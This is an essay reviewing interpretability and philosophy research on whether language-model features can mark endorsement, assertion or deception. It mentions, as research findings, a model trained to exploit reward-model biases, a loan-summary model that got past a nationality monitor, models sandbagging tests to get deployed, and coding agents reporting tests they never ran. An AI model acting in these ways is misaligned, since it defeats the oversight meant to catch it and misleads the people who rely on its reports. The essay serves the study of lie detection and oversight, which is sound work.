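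The consumer theory doesn't necessarily lead to endorsement. Survival determines whether a monkey's response was right, but a language model's initial training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token. Suppose a feature leads later layers to expect more praise of the poisoning. This improves prediction in the middle of the commander's letter, whether the commander is writing it or the historian is quoting it. So for a model trained only to predict text, the theory might well assign the feature the content "someone here approves of poisoning", which is the voice reading. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives later layers a different task, which could change the feature's content.

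### Scoring features by input and output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference between what activates a feature and what it makes a model write. They first used a technique called the logit lens to list 20 tokens for each feature. A language model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step directly to the feature's direction, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the direction would promote most if nothing else intervened.

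To compute the input score, the researchers took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fired strongly and found the token in each where its activation peaked. The score is the fraction of these tokens that appear on this list.

For the output score, they ran the neutral prompt "In my experience," through the model and added a large amount of the feature, equal to ten times the largest feature activation they recorded. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest as the next word. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the output score is the change in

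$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

from the ordinary run to the steered one. Two of their features show the contrast:

| | "Primary" feature | "Hair" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 22 |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Effect of steering | None, then "school" over and over | "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" |

The "primary" feature fires on the word "primary". Steering with it had no visible effect at low strengths, but at high strengths the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. None of the tokens where the "hair" feature peaked were on the list of hair words, yet steering with it gave a word on that list a probability of about 80%. Anyone who labelled the "hair" feature from the words it fires on would have missed this effect.

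Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed. The few features that scored highly on both often promoted words that commonly accompany the words they fired on. For instance, steering with a feature for "contact" produced "lenses".

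The output score also predicted which features were useful for steering. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed words on average, and 1.1 to 1.4 when the researchers kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. On AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered answers from 0 to 2, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average grade at one layer from 0.293 to 0.546. Prompting the model to include the topic scored 1.075. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the output score as one of several filters and came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but didn't match prompting.

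These results are good evidence that a feature's activating texts can be a poor guide to its effects. They are weaker evidence about features for approval or deceit, because both scores depend on a list of words, and no distinct set of words expresses approval of a poisoning. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Templeton and colleagues found their features for backdoors and sycophantic praise in a middle layer. A low score there may only mean that the feature does something more complicated than promoting a word.

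### Effects that change with the context

Steering with one prompt may also give a misleading picture of what a feature does in other contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. Borrowing terms from programming, they call a feature "value-like" if it carries fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France, and "pointer-like" if it helps with an operation, such as copying, whose result depends on the prompt.

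To see whether a feature had the same effect each time, they treated each set of changes as a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and averaged the similarity between all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If removing the feature always changes the scores in the same proportions, $C$ is 1. But suppose removing a copying feature lowers only the score of "apple" in one context and only the score of "car" in another. These changes are at right angles, so $C$ is 0, even though the feature helped the model copy a word both times.

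The pointer-like features clearly affected the model's performance. In one task, which used a made-up code where certain words stood for certain labels, removing nine of these features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. But individual features rarely had a consistent effect. Across four tasks and three types of autoencoder, the researchers selected 239 pointer-like features and could classify the pattern of effects for only 80. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and only three features pushed consistently in one direction.

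Value-like features were somewhat more orderly. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects with some simple structure. Only 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction. These results come from one layer of a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The many features that the method couldn't classify might also follow patterns it wasn't designed to detect.

A feature for endorsement would probably be pointer-like, since it has to apply to whatever claim the speaker is making. After "Poisoning the well was right", it might make a defence of poisoning more likely, while after "The river is clean", it might make a remark about fish more likely. The consumer theory allows for this because a feature can have the same function in every context while its effects vary, just as copying gives different outputs for different inputs. But a researcher would have to work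 out that function from many contexts, not from a single steering experiment.

### Representing a word and planning to write it

The clearest examples of features with different roles come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns features by imitating what some of the model's layers compute. They then graphed which features activated which others as the model chose its next word, and tested the graphs by suppressing or adding features in the model itself.

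Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for capitals, activate a group that the researchers named "say Austin" because its main effect is to make the model write "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". So the model represented Texas and used it to find the answer, without writing "Texas".

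Similarly, to complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model has to work out that 4 + 5 is 9 without writing 9 as its answer. The features for "4 + 5" push the model towards writing "9" by default. But when other features indicate that there is more to calculate, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

A model can also write a word without first representing what it means. One user told Claude to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the thing they spelled. Claude wrote "BOMB" and began giving instructions, then stopped. According to the graph, separate features had each promoted a letter, and nothing had combined them into the idea of a bomb. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb just after the word appeared, Claude could refuse immediately. That feature fires on text about making bombs,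 but here it led Claude to refuse to help make one.

The best evidence for reading features by what they make the model do comes from a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models have odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training then taught the model to exploit these biases.

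Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, fired almost exclusively on mentions of the study and the preferences it described. It also fired in all 100 short user–assistant conversations they tested, whatever the subject. When the same questions appeared without the conversation format, it fired on only one. In conversations, this feature and related ones helped produce the behaviour the documents described. One supposed preference was for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing these features cut the probability that the model would add such a rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

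A label based on ordinary text, something like "mentions of reward-model preferences", would have been accurate for those texts but would have missed what the feature did when the model acted as the assistant. The same feature took part both in mentioning a kind of behaviour and in carrying it out.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

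### Writing a claim without endorsing it

The distinction between "say" features and concept features doesn't match the one between use and mention, because making a model write a word doesn't determine what the word does in the sentence. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model is prompted for the opposite of "small", and the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark. "Say large" features produce the answer, "large", which is a mention of the word.

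A feature can make a model write "Poisoning the well was right" without showing whether the model is asserting it. The sentence could appear in the model's own answer, in a villain's speech or in a historian's quotation. In Goffman's terms, the model is the animator, the one who produces the words, but we still don't know who the principal is, the one whose position they express. This is also true when steering with features for personas or backdoors.

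The fact that the sentence is meaningful doesn't show that the model approves of what it says either. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's account of language, on which a word gets its meaning from its function as a social convention rather than from the speaker's mental state. If this is right, a model can write a meaningful defence of poisoning whether or not anything inside it amounts to approval. A novelist or a historian can rely on the same convention to write such a defence without approving of poisoning.

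A better steering test, run both inside and outside quotation marks, might separate a feature's effect on what a quoted voice says from its effect on what the writer endorses. For example, a historian's text could begin, "The commander wrote, 'Poisoning the well was right.' In my own view," with the feature added at the last word. An endorsement feature should make the historian more likely to agree. The feature could then be added inside a quotation from the commander's fiercest critic. If it makes the critic praise the poisoning while the historian's own opinion stays the same, it controls what a voice says and not what the writer endorses. Arad and colleagues' output score can't distinguish these effects because their prompt, "In my experience,", begins a first-person remark.

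### When prediction and control come apart

If a feature's meaning depends on its effects, it is a problem that some features predict behaviour well but can't change it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this a predict/control discrepancy and suggest how it could arise. Imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one:

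$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, the current word's toxicity appears along $v$ and the previous word's toxicity appears along $Av$. An autoencoder would treat these as two features, although both represent toxicity. Wattenberg and Viégas call them echo features.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last word of each prompt, which is often a harmless word like "the". The probe learns to read $Av$ and predicts toxic answers well. But if 90% of the model's tendency to write another toxic word comes from $v$ and 10% from $Av$, removing $Av$ reduces that tendency by only a tenth. The right combination of the two would work much better, but the researcher couldn't find it from the probe alone. Wattenberg and Viégas say this analysis is speculative, though they cite several experiments in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the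 best one for steering it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, found such a gap for deception. They had language models play a text version of the game *Among Us*, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without getting caught. To find candidate features, they compared a model's activations when it was told to pretend to be honest with its activations when it was told to pretend to be dishonest. They then used AUROC to measure how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates in the game. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the feature tends to rank crewmates as more deceptive than impostors.

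| Feature's label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The first two detected impostors well. But when the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with the best features, the impostors did not become more honest at any strength tried. They either behaved as before or, at higher strengths, began to hallucinate.

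The feature in the last row fired more for crewmates than for impostors, so reversing it would give a respectable score of 0.818. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to deception that someone is analysing rather than carrying out. This is plausible because crewmates have to work out who is lying, while impostors have reason to avoid the subject. If so, a feature labelled with "deception" and "lying" was tracking the players who talked about lies.

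### Detectors that don't steer

The first two features may still be good detectors, even though they failed to steer the model. A barometer predicts storms, but holding its needle at "fair" doesn't prevent them. Likewise, a feature might fire because a model has started to deceive, without contributing to the deception.

Steering can also fail when a feature does matter. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes often appear at the line break before the second line. Adding "rabbit" or "green" features there made the line end with the chosen word in 70% of tests on 25 poems. In one experiment that varied the steering position, changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break, so someone who steered only at other positions would have concluded that the features did nothing.

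A defender of the consumer theory can answer that if no later layer uses a feature, the feature carries information about deception but doesn't represent it for the model. The researcher who reads the feature is then its only consumer. This may not matter if the feature is used as an alarm, as long as it still correlates with deception. But there is reason to recheck the alarm after further training, because training puts no direct pressure on the model to keep a signal it doesn't use.

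Golechha and Garriga-Alonso raise a more serious worry about detection. Each impostor's prompt begins by stating that the player is an impostor, so a feature could separate impostors from crewmates by responding to that information instead of to deceit. Impostors also tell the truth some of the time, often to gain trust. A harder test would include a crewmate who repeats an impostor's lie word for word to expose it. A lie detector should fire only on the impostor, whether or not it can also be used to steer the model.

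## Doubts that any single feature can mark endorsement

Suppose a feature passed that test, firing on the impostor's lie but not when the crewmate repeated it. Some researchers would still hesitate to trust it, because deceiving someone may not be something a single feature can record. More fundamentally, some philosophers doubt that a chatbot makes assertions at all. If it doesn't, it can't lie or endorse a poisoning.

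### Describing a system and describing its parts

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The case against a single deception feature can start from this definition:

1. A strategic deceiver has aims and beliefs, including beliefs about what someone else believes.
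2. Saying that a system has certain aims and beliefs describes how the whole system would behave in many different situations.
3. Interpretability research describes the parts of a model, such as features and circuits, and what they compute.
4. A pattern in the behaviour of a whole system need not correspond to any one of its parts.
5. So we could know what every feature in a model computes and still not know whether the model is deceiving anyone.

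The second step relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. We say that a dog believes there is food on the table because this helps us predict that it will jump up when we leave the room. Saying that the commander endorses the poisoning likewise helps us predict that he will defend it when the town council objects, and perhaps do it again. Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what the person believes, so they would reject the second step and have more reason to expect a feature that marks endorsement.

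Chess illustrates the fourth step. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece so that a piece behind it can attack. A program that searches possible moves might play discovered attacks so often that its opponents prepare for them. But nothing inside the program has to stand for "discovered attack", because each one could result from a separate search. Looking for the part that represents them would be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

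Deception might also involve several features rather than a single one. A model might deceive by combining simpler states, such as a record of the facts, an estimate of what the listener believes and a goal. Each could have its own feature, and a detector would have to combine them. Or the model might have separate mechanisms for lying about different subjects, and a researcher who had found some of them wouldn't know whether there were more.

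The argument shows only that a single feature may not exist. Smith and colleagues don't find it very plausible that language models work like the chess program, and they consider it an empirical question whether the models have a consistent internal mechanism for deception.

### Finding a real lie

To answer that question, researchers need examples of models lying and examples of models being honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the examples of lying are missing. They adapt a classification from research on animals:

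| Level | In people and animals | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator always produces images that another network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | A dog whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden | A model gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice |
| Complex | A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

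Only complex deception depends on what the deceiver thinks the other party will believe, but it can look the same as conditioned deception from outside. One way to tell them apart is to change the other party's beliefs. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing the whine, the dog has probably just learned a habit.

The same question arises for a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its favouritism, or it may have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that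 only further experiments could confirm this.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and professional calm, as a novelist would. This counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but in Goffman's terms the principal was the secret agent, not Gemini.

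Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to come up in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would probably write such a prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. These questions may have suggested to the models that the prompts were tests, but the stage directions appeared without any such hint.

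In another case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon. The prompt told the model to reply with only a letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that was lying strategically would be unlikely to reveal the lie right away, so the wrong letter may have been a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to reply with a letter.

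A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts an earlier statement isn't always lying. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Yet after the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always worked. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. The researchers conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

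Bad labels can make the wrong feature look like the better lie detector. Suppose that 100 transcripts labelled as lies include 70 performances of a dishonest character and 30 real attempts to deceive. A feature that fired on every real attempt and nothing else would catch only 30% of the supposed lies, while a feature for playing a dishonest character would catch 70%.

We usually infer beliefs from actions by assuming we know what someone wants. An animal wants food and safety, so its behaviour shows where it thinks they are. This is harder with a language model, because we are unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. In an ordinary chat it only writes, so we can't see whether its actions contradict its words.

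### Refusal and known falsehoods

Refusal is the best counterexample to the idea that states like endorsement have no simple internal counterpart. Researchers have found a direction in some models that reliably triggers refusals, even though saying that a model has decided to refuse sounds like a description of the whole system. Other such states might therefore have simple counterparts too.

But refusal is an unusually favourable case. Developers train models directly to refuse certain requests, and anyone can recognize a refusal by reading it, so reliable labels are plentiful. Developers don't train models as directly to mark which claims the models endorse. Models also differ in how they refuse. According to Smith and colleagues, some reason about a request, while others respond to a superficial trigger. Researchers could usefully test whether the refusal direction is also active when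 a model writes a story in which a butler refuses to poison a guest. If it is, the direction has the same ambiguity as the sarcasm features, which fire on sarcastic characters as well as sarcastic authors.

A different reply is to look for known falsehoods, where a model believes one thing and says the opposite, whatever its reason. These are easier to produce than cases of strategic deception. A detector for them could also support an interrogation, in which a researcher asks the model whether it has just deceived anyone and uses the detector to check the answer.

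Smith and colleagues think this could work but would run into similar problems. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger might represent the answer as wrong, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Fiction is also difficult, because we could say either that a model playing a secret agent is always stating falsehoods, even when the agent tells the truth, or that lines in a story are not false at all.

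People can also deceive without saying anything false. A commander who poisoned the well this morning could mislead others by truthfully saying, "I drank from the well yesterday." A detector for known falsehoods is also the wrong tool for finding endorsement, because it would at best flag an insincere commander and would miss a sincere one.

The most promising remedy may be to study models that act. If a coding agent reports passing tests it never ran, the record of its actions contradicts its report. That may not show that it intended to deceive, since training could have taught it to write reassuring reports. Smith and colleagues also consider using a model's written reasoning, where an announced plan to deceive is usually unambiguous. But a detector tested only on such cases might be responding to the announcement. They don't consider any of these problems insurmountable.

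### Role-play all the way down

All of this assumes that a chatbot can mean what it says, which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. On their account, a language model continues a script that begins with a description of a helpful assistant, and it writes what such a character would plausibly say. They find no "true voice" behind the character, so they conclude that the chatbot can neither assert a falsehood in good faith nor deliberately deceive.

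Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which says that France are the champions. They interpret the model as playing a knowledgeable person who is speaking before Argentina's win, although the answer looks like an honest mistake.

The model doesn't commit to a single character either. They compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start, but the chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with one another. If the user gives up and asks for the object several times, the chatbot may name a different one each time, each fitting the earlier answers. In the same way, many characters remain possible at first, and the conversation gradually narrows the range.

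If this is right, there may sometimes be no fact about whether the speaker endorses the poisoning, just as there is no fact about which object the chatbot has in mind. One continuation of the conversation could defend it and another could condemn it. But some of what a model writes is settled in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme before Claude had written the line. Shanahan and colleagues also take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters, so a feature that recorded what the current character endorses would be compatible with their account.

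They focus on models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into commercial assistants, and that training may produce a steadier character. They also concede that the distinction between acting and merely playing a character who acts looks "a little moot" once the system can send emails. An extortion email frightens its recipient just as much when the model is only playing an extortionist.

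Shanahan has since explained that the point concerns how we should use words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that "belief" properly applies when someone can go and find things out, for example by looking into a pot to see whether it is full. A chatbot limited to text can't do this, but the word becomes more appropriate as a system gains vision, tools and a body. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), also by Shanahan, similarly suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory would narrow the gap between role-play and authenticity. On this view, whether an AI endorses a claim could depend on the system around the model as well as the features inside it.

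### Whether chatbots can assert

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) look for a position between the claim that chatbots assert and the claim that they don't. They give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Developers train chatbots to be informative, which gives some of their output the function of describing the world. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating, asking, pretending and quoting, and we treat a false statement differently when it appears in a story. Finally, like people who assert things, chatbots often defend and explain what they have said, and retract it when someone shows it is wrong.

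The objections concern what assertion requires. A speaker may have to understand the sentence, be capable of beliefs and intentions, and keep track of what the listener thinks. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn add that other people must be able to sanction a speaker for asserting falsehoods. Losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests, even though we can record how often it is wrong and training can make it responsive to our ratings. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a complaint button, which nobody would say makes assertions.

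One compromise is to treat the chatbot as a spokesman, like a child passing on her father's request for flour. Williams and Bayne reply that there is usually nobody whose message the chatbot is passing on, since no engineer at the company had its answer in mind. A second compromise is to say that users are playing make-believe with the chatbot, as children do with a cardboard fire engine. But then a chatbot would differ from a calculator only in being a more convincing toy, which Williams and Bayne find implausible.

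Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as toddlers do. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today partly meets the requirements for assertion, since she has a limited grasp of the word, some awareness of her listener and some responsiveness to correction. They think chatbots also partly meet the requirements, though not in the same ways. They cite experiments in which shifting a model's activations along a certain direction made it treat false statements as true, which suggests that models have states somewhat like beliefs.

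Others reply that nobody half-promises or half-asserts. Even if they are right, the abilities behind assertion clearly develop by degrees. On the graded view, it may be a mistake to look for a single endorsement feature in a chatbot, because its endorsement would consist of several abilities, and it could have some without the others. For example, it might defend a claim fluently while having nothing like a belief in it.

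Defenders of chatbot assertion can also give up the word "assert" and say that chatbots only "quasi-assert". Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller observe that a passenger learns about a delayed flight from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. If so, it may not matter whether the state behind the announcement should be called a belief.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that in the best cases people pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the listener, a disposition to give the listener's goal proper weight and speak accordingly. Taking advantage of that respect without returning it would be freeloading, so we owe respect to anyone who cooperates with us in this way. We owe no such respect to present-day language models, so Almotahari concludes that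 they don't have it for us and therefore can't assert. Attributing "quasi-respect" to chatbots instead doesn't help, because a state we had no obligation to return would not play the same role.

The argument depends entirely on its moral premise. A well-trained assistant does appear to adjust its answers to the user's goal, so one could reverse the argument and conclude that we owe the assistant something. One could also deny that such a disposition always creates a debt. The conclusion is also narrower than it seems, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge and allows that others use the word more broadly.

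### Meaning without a speaker's intention

If chatbots don't assert anything, their sentences may seem meaningless too. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Emily Bender and colleagues reject the first claim and call the meaning an illusion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

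Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim because it already fails for people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. The sentence is then false, and would be marked wrong in a quiz, although the speaker didn't mean to talk about rats. On their account, words have their ordinary meaning if the process that selects them has the right causal history. A chatbot's words qualify because it acquired them from human text.

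They explicitly separate this from the question of whether the chatbot itself asserted or meant anything. So on their account, as on Millikan's, a chatbot can write a meaningful defence of the poisoning without endorsing it. A company still has reason to detect such a defence, because someone could believe it and act on it.

Even if a chatbot can't make assertions, it could still represent other speakers' assertions. A feature could still mark that the poisoner, unlike the historian, endorses the poisoning.

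### Moore's paradox

It is easier to test whether models grasp what assertion involves than whether they make assertions. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" could be true, since many gates are closed without our believing it, but it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

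The researchers built such sentences from 200 simple claims and gave them to Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. A character called Robin says the sentence, and the model judges whether it makes sense. Overall, the models accepted it less often than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more often than "The side gate is closed, but it isn't". People rank the three in the same order. On average, no model family accepted the sentence more often when it was reworded or had material inserted in the middle.

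They then changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says the same words as before. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the rate at which models said that Robin made sense:

| Sentence | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
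| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is the most useful control. It has the same absurd form and the same classroom, but Robin isn't reading "It's my turn" from the worksheet. The models therefore distinguished what Robin read out from what Robin asserted, even within a single scene, which is close to the distinction between the historian and the poisoner.

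Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations, giving the facts, Robin's evidence, Robin's belief and what Robin was doing. As a "speaker", each model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a situation. As a "listener", it rated how likely each situation was, given a sentence. If $s$ is a situation and $u$ a sentence, a listener who reasons about the speaker should follow

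$$P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid s)$$

In particular, if Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing it should rule that situation out.

As speakers, most models followed the norm that one should assert only what one believes. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but, looking down, can't believe it. Most models predicted that Robin would say it is not safe, rather than "It is safe, but I don't believe that". As listeners, however, they judged that Robin might well say the latter in that situation. With written reasoning, models as listeners still considered possible between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without written reasoning, they did so for 2% to 34%.

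In three of the situations, Robin made no ordinary assertion but read from notes, teased a worried friend by pretending to doubt something, or misspoke from exhaustion. The results for these situations can be uneven. When Robin was teasing, the smallest Qwen model gave 69% of its weight to "I don't know", although Robin did know, so it didn't apply the norm of belief to teasing. But when someone asked Robin to read out notes that Robin knew were wrong, the model gave 70% to Robin stating the truth and only 13% to the sentence in the notes. Teasing appears in only one of the 12 situations, so there is less evidence about it than about reading aloud.

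The models' written reasoning suggests where the mismatch comes from. When the sentence appeared without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the reasoning traces by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. They never worked out what Robin could assert based on Robin's evidence and belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes.

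That conclusion seems a little too strong. The worksheet test kept the sentence the same and changed only the act, so the models must have learned something about acts. A rule that sincere assertion implies belief is also a requirement on speakers, even if a model applies it from memory. The mismatch does show that a model may not be able to use its knowledge of this requirement in every task that needs it. A feature that tracked assertion in one task might therefore fail to activate in another.

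The experiment measured answers, not activations, so it can't show which features, if any, distinguish reading from asserting. It also concerned only Robin's assertions. A model might judge those correctly without making any of its own, just as someone can know the rules of chess without ever having played. The reverse is also possible, since a toddler can tell her mother about the zoo without being able to judge Moore's sentence. To test whether a model makes assertions itself, researchers would have to put it in Robin's place. For example, an agent planning a delivery could state in its own voice that the side gate is closed, and on another occasion read out the same sentence from a document it has reason to distrust. If it were asserting only in the first case, then in that case it should send the driver to another entrance, defend the claim if challenged, and withdraw it if shown that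 the gate is open.

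## Whether models keep track of whose attitude is whose

The models in Zheng and colleagues' worksheet test distinguished what Robin read aloud from what Robin asserted, so they must have had some record of who was committed to what. There are two main views of what this record looks like. On the first, a model's vectors mark whose attitude is being expressed as the text goes along, and a feature or probe could read the mark at the relevant token. On the second, the model stores each attitude where it first appears and looks it up when a later word depends on it. In that case, a monitor that reads one token at a time might find no record of whose attitude it is at most tokens, even in a model that never confuses the historian's attitudes with the commander's.

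### Directions for emotions

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The stories could not name the emotion and had to convey it in other ways, such as sweaty palms or a shaking voice.

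The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its vectors over each story, starting at the 50th token. If $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_e$ is the average for all stories about emotion $e$, the direction for that emotion is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{e'}$$

They then removed the main ways in which the model's vectors varied across unemotional dialogues, since that variation had nothing to do with emotion.

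These directions are not sparse autoencoder features. The researchers chose the emotions in advance, and each direction has a value, possibly negative, at every token. The study therefore shows what information the vectors contain, but not whether an autoencoder would learn a separate feature for it.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. The core results about how emotions relate to one another held up, except for the scale from calm to intense emotions. But at least 52% of the directions peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The token where a direction peaks may therefore be a poor guide to what caused the peak, let alone to whose emotion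 it is.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

To see whether the directions separate the user's emotions from the assistant's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood. In one, a user who hasn't slept for 24 hours cheerfully plans to drive through the night. The researchers measured the directions at the end of the user's message and at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The values at these two points had a correlation of only 0.11. The values at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than the values on the user's message did (0.59).

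Eight messages are a small sample, and the result could reflect a change of tone rather than a record of who feels what. A second experiment addressed this. The researchers had a model write conversations between a person and an AI, each with a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy AI. For every emotion they then computed four directions, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn the tokens came from:

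| | On the user's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The direction for the user's anger on the user's turns was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns. The two other-speaker directions (the user's anger on the assistant's turns and the assistant's anger on the user's turns) were also similar to each other, but present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular. If the model had one direction for "the user is angry" and another for "the assistant is angry", each party's direction would match across both speakers' turns.

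The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so these directions work more like the words "I" and "you" than like names. The model represents an angry user's anger with one direction while the user is typing and with the other once the assistant begins to answer. The researchers found no direction reserved for the assistant's emotions, though they don't rule one out.

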